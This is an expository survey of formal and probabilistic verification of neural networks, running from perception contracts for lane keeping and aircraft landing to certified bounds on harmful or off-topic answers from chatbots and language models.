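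Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They trained a small detector to recognise right-hand bends from the values in one of the network's last layers. Using a verifier, they found no values, within the range produced by the training images, for which the detector reports a right-hand bend and the network suggests steering far left. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend.

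The proof covers every combination of layer values in that range that the detector labels as a right-hand bend. To extend it to actual bends, Cheng and colleagues assume that the detector is right about every possible image. If the detector misses some bends, the proof does not cover those images, which make up a share γ of all images. For example, if 10% of images show right-hand bends and the detector misses 5% of those, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof leaves out one bend in twenty. For some concepts, such as vehicles in neighbouring lanes, the detector did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network's last layers had already discarded this information.

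Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid training a detector for each concept. They use CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which represents both pictures and text as lists of 512 numbers. A picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions in this space. Their specification language, Con_spec, compares how strongly two concepts are present in an image. One of its rules is

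predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

If the network answers "truck", the image must match "wheels" more closely than "ears". Similarly, "has wheels" means that "wheels" scores higher than the other concepts on a chosen list.

To check the rule on a separate image classifier, Mangal and colleagues average CLIP's representations of several captions about wheels to get a direction w, and do the same for ears to get e. They then fit a linear map (plus a constant) that turns the classifier's internal representation of an image into an approximation v of CLIP's representation. The rule requires v to be closer in angle to w than to e. The length of v cancels out, which leaves

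v · (w/‖w‖ − e/‖e‖) > 0.

This condition is linear in v. The last layer of the classifier is also linear, so a solver can check each rule in seconds.

The method was tested on RIVAL-10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, which people had labeled for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. The classifier was right on 96.73% of test images. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images in that class had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, and pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 rules. All ten classes together have 522 rules. The linear map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations of the test images.

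The proofs succeeded only in small regions. Mangal and colleagues drew boxes around the internal representations of training images and kept only the rules that held for over 95% of the training images. For trucks and cars, they report three boxes in which no rule was violated, but each contained a single point. They compare their results to local robustness proofs. In larger boxes, the solver found violations, often at points that probably don't correspond to any real image.

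### Whether the concept detector is right

Mangal and colleagues say that their proofs are sound only relative to the map from images to concepts. They tested this map by counting how often the rules for a class held on test images of that class. For trucks, the rates were high except for rules that involved text. These rates are weak evidence that the map recognises wheels, because a "wheels" score that rose whenever the image showed a truck would also pass the test. Comparing the map's scores with the human labels for each photograph would be a stronger test. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which concerns classifiers that use named concepts to decide, treats labels from vision-language models as approximate substitutes for the true ones.

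More seriously, the concept scores come from the classifier's own representation of the image, so if the classifier represents a plane as a ship, the scores may describe a ship too. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, the classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP identified the plane when given the image directly, but output "ship" when given the classifier's representation through the linear map. The classifier can therefore satisfy a rule about ships when the image shows a plane. A proof of the rule shows that the last layer's outputs agree with the concepts in the representation, but not that the representation matches the photograph.

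Later work by largely the same group suggests that this happens often. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the concepts to locate errors in a classifier trained on the same photographs. They traced about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, and 90% of those caused by adversarial changes, to the part of the network that builds the representation, which the Con_spec proofs do not cover. They used the rules to flag suspicious answers instead of proving properties, and detected both kinds of error with about 80% accuracy.

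## Specifying the whole system and the error it tolerates

Because safe behaviour is easier to specify for a whole vehicle than for its perception, *VERIFAI* tests systems against requirements on the vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from traffic cones. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car and some cones, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the cones. The toolkit varied details such as the objects' positions, the broken-down car's colour and the moving car's speed, and searched for runs that violated the requirement. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

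A search of this kind can find failures but cannot prove there are none. To prove that a car stays in its lane, engineers need equations for how the car moves and steers, which they have, and a limit on the network's mistakes. A perception contract supplies that limit by bounding how far the network's estimate may be from the truth while the whole system stays safe. Engineers start from the requirement that the car stays in its lane and work out how accurate the estimate has to be, so they don't have to specify what it means to recognise a lane correctly.

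### How much error a car can tolerate

Suppose a car two metres wide drives in a lane four metres wide. It stays in the lane as long as its offset y, the distance from the middle of the car to the centre of the lane, is at most 1 metre on either side. Offsets to the right are positive. Once a second, a network estimates the offset from a camera image, and the controller moves the car back by half of the estimate ŷ. Meanwhile, wind can push the car by up to 0.2 metres either way. The next offset is

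y′ = y − 0.5ŷ + w, where |w| ≤ 0.2.

If the network's error is e, so that ŷ = y + e, this becomes y′ = 0.5y − 0.5e + w. The size of y′ is at most 0.5|y| + 0.5|e| + 0.2, so the car is certain to stay in the lane if

|e| ≤ 1.6 − |y|.

This inequality is a perception contract. The error it allows depends on where the car is:

| True offset | Largest error allowed | Worst offset one second later |
|---|---|---|
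| 0 m | 1.6 m | 1 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.1 m | 1 m |
| 1 m | 0.6 m | 1 m |

If the car starts in the lane and every estimate satisfies the contract, the car is still in the lane after one second and, by the same argument, after every second that follows.

Suppose that at dusk the car is 0.9 metres to the right and the network reports 0.1 metres. The error is 0.8 metres, but the contract allows only 0.7. The controller moves the car only 5 centimetres to the left, so a gust of wind to the right can leave it at 1.05 metres, over the lane marking. On a calm evening, the car would have ended up at 0.85 metres and nobody would have noticed the error. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends checking estimates against the contract during trials, instead of only checking whether the car stayed safe. Such trials need extra sensors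 to measure the car's true position.

The contract in this example also rejects some harmless errors. If the network had reported 1.7 metres, the error would again have been 0.8 metres, but the car would have moved safely towards the centre.

### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define contracts in general terms. Let h(x, c) be the component's estimate when the system is in state x under conditions c, such as the lighting. The contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each state. The component conforms to the contract if

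for every state x and all conditions c in the chosen ranges: h(x, c) ∈ M(x).

The contract must also be correct, meaning that the system would stay safe with any component whose estimates always lie in M(x). If both conditions hold, and the chosen states include every state the system can reach, the system is safe with the real component. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning because the proof about the vehicle assumes what the perception component must guarantee.

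A contract for a learned component must be loose enough for the network to meet and strict enough to prove the system safe. Every component meets a contract that permits any estimate, but such a contract is useless for proving safety. Requiring estimates to be exactly right makes the safety proof as easy as possible, but no real network meets that requirement.

Engineers can prove correctness with established tools because it concerns distances, angles and equations of motion. To prove conformance, they would need a description of every image the camera could take in each state, because h includes the camera. Image generators are an attempt to supply that description. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can formally prove conformance, and they test it instead.

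### Contracts for lane keeping

Astorga and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric vehicle in a four-metre lane. It travels at 2.5 to 3 metres per second and updates its steering 20 times a second. A published lane-detection network, LaneNet, provides the estimates of the offset d and of the angle ψ between the car's heading and the lane. The controller steers by an angle of

ψ + arctan(0.45 d / v),

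up to a fixed maximum, where v is the speed.

The safety argument uses V = √(d² + ψ²), which is zero when the car is centred and aligned with the lane. Astorga and colleagues first required that V never increase. The car can meet this requirement with perfect perception, but near the centre line even a tiny perception error can make the car appear to be on the wrong side, so the controller steers it away from the centre. They therefore relaxed the rule to allow any change that leaves V at 1 or below. The car starts with an offset d of at most 1.2 metres and an angle ψ of at most 15 degrees, so V starts at no more than 1.23. Under the relaxed rule V can never exceed that value, which keeps the offset well within their safety limit of 2 metres.

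These equations are too complicated to yield a simple formula for the allowed error, as in the worked example. Astorga and colleagues instead searched for contracts that fit the network's actual errors. They generated 24,144 images with known offsets and angles, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. They ran the network on every image and divided the car's possible states into 40 regions. For each region, the search went as follows:

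1. A learning program fits a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that accepts all the harmless estimates seen so far and rejects the harmful ones.
2. A solver looks for an estimate that the tree accepts but that would break the rule about V.
3. If the solver finds one, the learning program adds it to the harmful examples and tries again. If not, the tree becomes the contract.

With the more expressive of two sets of rules, the search found a contract for each of the 40 regions. In 30 of them, every estimate in the data was harmless. In the other ten, some estimates were harmful. The contracts for those ten regions cover only the harmless estimates, so they show where the danger is but do not remove it. For example, when the car was near the edge of the road and pointing outwards, the network often failed and the controller steered the car off the road.

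Even the correctness half has a gap, because Astorga and colleagues sometimes accepted the contract without technically proving it, as they acknowledge. They did this when the solver, which uses approximations, returned only false alarms (estimates that the tree already rejected).

They then ran 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In regions where the original data had no harmful estimates, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of new estimates as harmless or harmful. In the other regions, they correctly classified 80% to 89%, depending on the set of rules. These figures measure how well the contracts separate harmless estimates from harmful ones, not how often the network satisfies the contracts. The test images came from the same simulator as the images used to build the contracts.

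### Contracts for landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. For each state, the contract permits all estimates within a set distance of a central value. Li and colleagues fitted the central values and distances to samples so that a chosen share of the estimates fell within the permitted range.

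Their method also searches for lighting conditions in which the landing is safe. It starts with a range of brightness levels and sun angles and calculates every position the aircraft could reach under the contract. If some of those positions lie outside the permitted corridor, the method removes conditions in which perception is poor, fits a new contract and repeats the calculation. After 12 rounds, all the positions lay inside the corridor.

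The method excluded much of the very dim and very bright light, and also a range of nearly normal light in which sun glare made the runway too bright for the network. An engineer listing acceptable conditions by hand could easily have missed that range. The exclusions were mostly justified, since eight of ten simulated landings under the excluded conditions left the corridor.

Li and colleagues estimated conformance with Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

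p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

They wanted the true share to be at least 90%, with a margin of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence, which requires about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000 and found that 92.4% satisfied the contract, so the true share should be at least 91.5%. The inequality strictly applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but this method fits the contract to the same samples. The resulting error is probably small if the contract is simple.

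A larger problem is that the safety theorem requires every estimate to satisfy the contract. In 30 landings that Li and colleagues simulated under the accepted conditions, about 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 estimates did so, which leaves an average of 14 violations per landing. All 30 landings stayed in the corridor, although one left the region calculated as reachable. A single bad estimate often does little harm because the controller can correct the aircraft's path at the next step, but the proof does not cover such recovery. As a test alone, the 30 successful landings rule out only failure rates above 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

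Li and colleagues acknowledge that the conformance estimate also depends on the usual sampling assumption. Their analysis varied the light and the sun's angle, so it would not cover a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway.

### Correcting estimates during operation

A contract states which estimates are acceptable for each true state, but in operation a car has only the estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an estimate ŷ, they consider the set

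M⁻¹(ŷ) = {x : ŷ ∈ M(x)},

which contains every state in which the contract permits that estimate. If the component conforms, the true state must be in this set. Their method picks the riskiest safe state in the set and has the controller act as if that were the true one. For example, if the camera puts the car ahead at 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes for a car at 22 metres.

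Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if the component conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is natural for braking, since braking early enough for a near car is early enough for a distant one, but it is less natural for steering. In the worked example, an estimate of 0.1 metres is compatible with any true offset from 0.75 metres left to 0.85 metres right. Steering as if the car were at the right-hand extreme would push a car at the left-hand extreme out of its lane.

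In September 2026 they reported tests in CARLA, in which a simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception the car was safe in all of them, but with the real networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the method did not achieve safety just by stopping the car.

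In each of the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set, so the theorem did not apply. Miao and colleagues had trained another neural network to produce these sets, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The failures depended heavily on the controller. One controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios and another in only six, although the roads, weather and perception networks were the same. This suggests that conformance depends partly on where a controller takes the car, so engineers may have to test conformance again when they change the controller.

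### What happens when perception breaks the contract

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is when its perception violates them. Their method uses error probabilities instead of a strict bound. These probabilities vary with the conditions, and averaging them can mislead. For example, a network for taxiing aircraft estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each lighting condition and bound the probability of failure as conditions change.

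Measured error rates are themselves uncertain. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) model a car that must brake for an obstacle, using a range for the probability of detection in each band of distances. They widen the range once to allow for limited data, and again because detection gets harder with distance even within a band. They prove that the resulting safety bounds hold with a chosen confidence, provided that the second widening is large enough. They set its size using a curve fitted to the data. It was mostly large enough in their experiments, but they leave the theory behind this assumption to future work.

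Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, separate the question of whether a system is safe under its assumptions from the question of whether those assumptions hold where it will operate. They first use data from the original environment to calculate a range for the probability of each estimation error. In the verification step, a program finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that any error rates within these ranges could produce, written 1 − β. In the validation step, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the original ranges. The result has the form

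with confidence 1 − γ, the system behaves safely with probability at least 1 − β.

Reporting the two numbers separately helps an engineer see where an argument is weak. If 1 − β is 0.99 and 1 − γ is 0.4, for example, the system would be very safe under the assumed error rates, but those rates probably don't apply in the new environment. A more precise proof would not help much, and the engineer would do better to build a new model from local data.

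Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint. The validation confidence was between 65% and 78% for four datasets from the original environment, and zero for ten altered environments in which the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They excluded smaller changes to the environment because they could not clearly classify them. An engineer would most need the method in those cases.

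The reported confidences are also medians over all the states. The lowest value was unstable for states with little data, but the theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method. A median of 70% doesn't show how poorly the assumptions fit in up to half of the states.

Published guarantees often leave out such assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems in which software controls physical equipment, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee, but sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for modelling. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees.

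These figures may overstate the problem, because some of the papers may concern systems without cameras and, according to the survey, broader modelling assumptions sometimes include perception implicitly. But an authority cannot ask for evidence to support an unstated assumption.

### From one vehicle to the world

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much broader version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), for AI systems in general, including highly autonomous ones. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the car in the worked example, the world model is the equation for the next offset, and the specification is that the offset stays within 1 metre.

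The proposal avoids specifying the right output for every input, but critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with how structural engineers model forces on buildings and bridges. A bridge model needs loads and material properties, but a model for an AI system that talks to people also needs to include how they might respond to anything the system says. Their replies become the system's next inputs, so the world model has to cover the same open input space that made the network hard to specify.

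*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal and names Dickson's essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. A critic commenting on this defence asks how one would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", a model that includes every way people might behave, and how to specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology.

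Supporters reply that a guarantee does not require a completely accurate world model. Cryptography and the verification of aircraft controllers already provide useful guarantees from simplified models. Developers could also switch the system to a safe mode when they see signs that the model is wrong. One supporter expects building the world model to be hard, but no harder than the problems in other approaches to AI safety, such as working out what happens inside a neural network.

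The reply is convincing for systems with a few measurable variables. Perception contracts use the same idea, since they allow for a range of errors without predicting the exact one. But the range has to be wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to prove something. For human behaviour, there may be no such range. A model that allows people to respond to a message in any way at all is sound, but hardly any message can be proved safe under it.

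*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but says that sound world models "remain challenging to construct". It also describes a more limited approach, in which developers turn some of what a network has learned into formally verified code. Its example is a physicist who can program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the one they use to recognise their own mother, which suggests that this approach would leave perception largely in the network.

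Critics complained about the lack of demonstrations, and a supporter replied in the proposal's first year that no researcher in the programme had promised major projects for 2024. Some researchers preferred to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to get better at writing code and translating mathematics into formal language. Such advances make proofs easier to produce and could help people write world models, but they do not show that a model matches the world.

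In 2026, researchers were still setting out what a verifiable world model would require. In February, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposed agents that would learn a predictive model together with a formally analysable version of it. As evidence that this is feasible, it cited separate results, such as methods for measuring how far a simplified model departs from the original. In October, Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on. Errors can enter at any stage, from the first observation to the feedback that updates the model. Yu also identified the measurements still needed to connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation.

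## Language inputs: sentences, prompts and restricted phrasing

Some requirements on conversational systems, which take text as input, are short. One is that a chatbot must disclose that it is not human when a user asks. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this requirement as a test case because lawmakers have proposed making it compulsory. Users can ask the question in more ways than anyone can list, including "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?"

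Text also lacks the smooth structure that proofs about images rely on. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but there is no equivalent small change to a word such as "robot". Two questions with the same meaning may have no words in common, and adding a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example of the medical query "pain when straightening knee", which becomes a different query with "no" in front of it.

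### Changing a few words

The closest equivalent of local robustness is to require that a classifier keep its answer when a few words change. *S-GBT* (2026) gives each word in a sentence x a set of synonyms and requires

f(x′) = f(x) for every sentence x′ made from x by swapping words for their synonyms.

If each of 20 words in a sentence can be replaced by any of eight synonyms, the specification covers 9²⁰ sentences, or about 10¹⁹. *CluCERT* (2025) instead looks for a number d such that the answer stays the same after any change to at most d words.

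Both properties are exact, but they capture meaning poorly. With d = 1, a certificate for "Are you a robot?" also covers "Are you a liar?", so it guarantees the wrong answer to one of them. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with altered digits. Synonym lists reduce such mistakes, but *S-GBT* builds its lists from words that lie close together in a learned vector space, where opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can be close because people use them in similar sentences. Even replacing a word with a true synonym can change the correct answer. Casadio and colleagues cite a task in which replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Neither property connects "Are you a robot?" with "Am I speaking with a person?", because the second question has two more words.

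### A region around the paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues try to cover rewordings more directly. They verify a small classifier that reads each message before the chatbot does and decides whether it asks about the system's identity. If it does, the system can give a fixed answer that someone has approved in advance. The method has five steps:

1. Take a sentence that asks the question and generate variants of it, by adding typing errors, changing words or having a language model rephrase it.
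2. Use an embedding model to turn each variant into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train these models to put sentences with similar meanings close together.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all the vectors, after rotating the axes to make it fit tightly.
4. Train the classifier on the points in the box that it finds hardest.
5. Use a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the same answer at every point in the box.

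Suppose that an embedding consists of only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and that the classifier answers "asks about identity" when 2v₁ − v₂ − 0.4 is positive:

| Sentence | v₁ | v₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Am I speaking with a person? | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| R u a bot | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in v₁ and from 0.3 to 0.6 in v₂. The score reaches its minimum of 0.2 in the corner where v₁ = 0.6 and v₂ = 0.6. The classifier therefore gives the right answer throughout the box, including for any other sentence whose vector falls inside.

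A fourth sentence, "Aren't you a chatbot?", lies at v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.1. Its score is 0.3, so the classifier gets all four sentences right. But adding it enlarges the box, which now has a corner at v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.6, where the score is −0.2. The proof therefore fails, even though there may be no sentence at that corner.

### The embedding gap

The failed proof is one result of the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region of the embedding space and the set of sentences it is meant to represent. Most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can invert the embedding to find which sentences a region contains.

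The gap also means that a verified box can contain sentences with the wrong meaning. One of the identity questions in the data is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase it, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" That sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will still treat it as an identity question.

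Smaller boxes are easier to prove things about but contain fewer new sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off on a dataset of 6,800 messages, half of which call for disclosure or may do so. They generated 144,500 variants of the identity questions and counted how many fell inside each kind of region:

| Region | Proved by the verifier ERAN | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each question (±0.005) | 88.67% | 1.95% |
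| Larger cube around each question (±0.05) | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around word-level variants of each question | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| One box around nearly all the questions | 0.00% | 50.91% |

The tiny cubes have an excellent proof rate but are almost useless. The boxes around variants have a higher proof rate than cubes of similar volume and are more useful. However, the 47.67% includes boxes that the verifier could not prove, and the test variants came partly from the same rules as the variants used to build the boxes.

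Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 11.69% of the word-level boxes. Training on the hardest points in each box raised this to 45.12%, while only adding the variants to the training data did not help (11.30%).

In their final experiments, Casadio and colleagues used more varied paraphrases and discarded those whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. They also applied the method to a second dataset, in which the classifier has to recognise medical questions so that the chatbot can decline to answer them:

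| | Identity questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 3,400 | 989 |
| Boxes proved | 21.89% | 73.47% |
| Variants inside proved boxes | 21.65% | 70.6% |
| Proved boxes found to contain a wrong sentence | 3 | 0 |

Casadio and colleagues report an embedding error of 0.09%, which counts the three bad boxes as a share of all 3,400. Only about 744 boxes were proved, and three is 0.4% of those. The rate is still low, though it depends on which wrong sentences the testers tried. Two people checked 50 sampled paraphrases that Vicuna wrote for the identity dataset, before any filtering. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label and the other 24%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Some of the sentences that define the boxes may therefore have the wrong label.

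A classifier that flagged every message would also pass these proofs, and training a classifier to pass them pushes it towards flagging more messages. On ordinary test messages, the share of identity questions it caught rose from 91% to 99%, while its precision, the share of flagged messages that were identity questions, fell from 96% to 85%. That may be a good trade for a chatbot that has to disclose, since an unnecessary disclosure does little harm. With a larger embedding model, however, precision fell to 63%.

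Engineers can check whether a new message falls inside a proved box, which makes this specification more usable than one for images. But they hardly need the classifier for messages inside a box, because a program could flag them all. The difficult messages fall outside the boxes, as more than three quarters of the variants of identity questions did.

The method also assumes that changing a text's wording moves its vector less than changing its meaning does. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a condition of this kind on text from a question-answering dataset. It held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries chosen to be difficult, and questions about a chatbot's identity are usually short.

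### Classifiers that screen for harm

Developers also put classifiers called guardrails in front of large language models to catch harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three guardrails they had trained themselves. They consider defining a meaningful and tractable neighbourhood around a piece of text an open problem, so they too worked with vectors, taken from just before the network's final layer. That layer computes a weighted sum, so they could check a whole box of vectors by finding its worst corner, as in the two-number example. The proof covers only the final layer, not the much larger network that turns text into vectors.

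Kezins and colleagues built boxes around 10,000 toxic texts. The property failed for all three guardrails, both with one large box and with many smaller ones. These failures, which they describe as verifiable safety holes, are less informative than that description suggests, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already scored 0.07 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the threshold. A single box that contains a misclassified text can never pass, and running the guardrail on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same errors.

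Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the guardrail would flag. The figure was 90% for a guardrail based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. Yet the Llama guardrail was the most accurate in ordinary tests, where it caught all 100 harmful texts. The fitted distribution probably describes its vectors badly, because they had to ignore correlations between the numbers in each vector to fit it. With a lower threshold, the BERT figure rose to 100%, but the guardrail then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

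### When the output is text as well

A classifier has a handful of possible answers, but a language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible answers of length L, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for 50,000 tokens and a length of 100. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that this number does not depend on the model's parameters, so the answers of a smaller model with the same vocabulary would be just as impossible to enumerate.

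Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so researchers ask how probable an unacceptable answer is. Recent certificates bound this probability for a random prompt, for one fixed prompt or for every prompt. They differ mainly in what happens to the bound when the prompts change.

### A bound over a distribution of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. In one program, based on earlier work, the developer supplies a graph whose nodes are questions that invite harmful answers and whose edges join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves to a neighbouring question twice and asks the model all three in one conversation. A separate judge, which may be a language model, labels each answer. The run counts as a success if all three answers are safe. After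 many independent runs, binomial confidence bounds give a range for the probability of success.

With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. They also showed with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it.

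These results show that a model is unsafe, which is the easier direction. A developer can demonstrate a serious fault with any distribution of realistic prompts, but to demonstrate safety, the distribution has to resemble actual use. Suppose that a certificate limits failures to 1%, and that 5% of the prompts in use are of a kind the program never generates. The model might fail on all of those, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

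0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595,

or nearly 6%. A few unforeseen prompts can therefore matter more than the certified figure.

Even if the distribution is right, the bound applies only to average behavior. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine in 99% of sampled conversations might always deny it to users who prefer one particular wording, and the certificate would still be correct.

The judge must also stay the same between runs, and the calculation does not test whether its judgements are correct. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the judge's error rate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tune an existing safety judge so that the changes can be described in very few bits. The bound combines the judge's errors on the training examples with a penalty for the length of that description, because a short description leaves little room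 to memorise the examples. For one judge, they cut the description from 576 bits to 80.

Lamb and colleagues' bound holds with 95% confidence, but only while the model being judged, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its method of choosing tokens and the distribution of users' prompts all stay the same. They require a new calculation after any change that alters the distribution of conversations. A developer who rewrites a system prompt may therefore lose the certificate for the judge as well as the one for the chatbot.

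### A sound bound for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt, so they don't have to decide which prompts are typical. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The model gives the probability of every branch, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

The method of Nazeri and colleagues searches this tree for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Suppose the model begins an answer with "Sure" with probability 0.02, and the next few tokens then make it harmful with probability 0.1. That path adds 0.002 to the total. The search can stop there, because under their definition an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, however many harmful answers the search misses. They can therefore guide the search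 with a rough measure of which tokens tend to lead to harm, without weakening the guarantee.

Such a result can prove that the probability of a harmful answer is at least a certain value, but not that the model is safe. For an upper limit, Nazeri and colleagues use sampling. After 1,000 harmless answers, their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.53% at 99% confidence. In principle, the tree could also supply a sound upper limit by adding up the probabilities of complete answers known to be harmless and subtracting the total from 1. But a model spreads its probability over so many harmless wordings that a search would rarely find enough of them to make this limit useful.

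The guarantee also depends on an oracle that labels answers as harmful, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. If the oracle is a classifier, the bound is exact for what the classifier would flag. The method also requires that harm cannot be undone. It therefore suits the requirement that a chatbot never claim to be human, since a false claim remains in the answer, but not the requirement to disclose, which an answer may still meet in its last sentence.

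Changing the prompt removes the guarantee. Even an added comma can change every probability in the tree, so a developer would have to run the search again. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, has the same effect. In one example, sampling the same model with the same prompt found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

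In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) study chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. They obtain an upper bound, valid for every prompt, on the probability that the chatbot gives any particular off-topic answer.

Their system uses two models. The large model L reads the user's prompt x and proposes an answer y. The small model G has learned only from text on the intended topic, and it never sees the prompt. It gives the probability G(y) that it would have produced the same text itself. If y has N tokens, the system accepts it only if

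L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y),

where the developer chooses k. If it rejects y, the large model tries again, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer. Each attempt produces y with probability L(y | x), so the chance that the whole system M gives this answer satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y) for every prompt x.

The right-hand side does not contain x, which is why the choice of prompt makes no difference.

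Suppose an off-topic answer has ten tokens, the small model gives each a probability of 0.01, k = 2 and T = 1. The bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, even for a prompt that would make the large model almost certain to give that answer. For an on-topic answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.05 under the small model and 0.1 under the large one, the ratio is 2 per token, which is below the limit of 4, so the answer is accepted.

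To relate such numbers to a deployer's needs, Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 300 million a year. If the deployer can tolerate one off-topic answer a year from a list of forbidden ones, they recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. But this limit applies to the probability of each answer separately. With 1,000 answers on the list, the combined probability could reach 10⁻⁶, which allows about 300 such answers a year. The deployer would need a limit nearer 10⁻¹² to be sure of meeting the original target.

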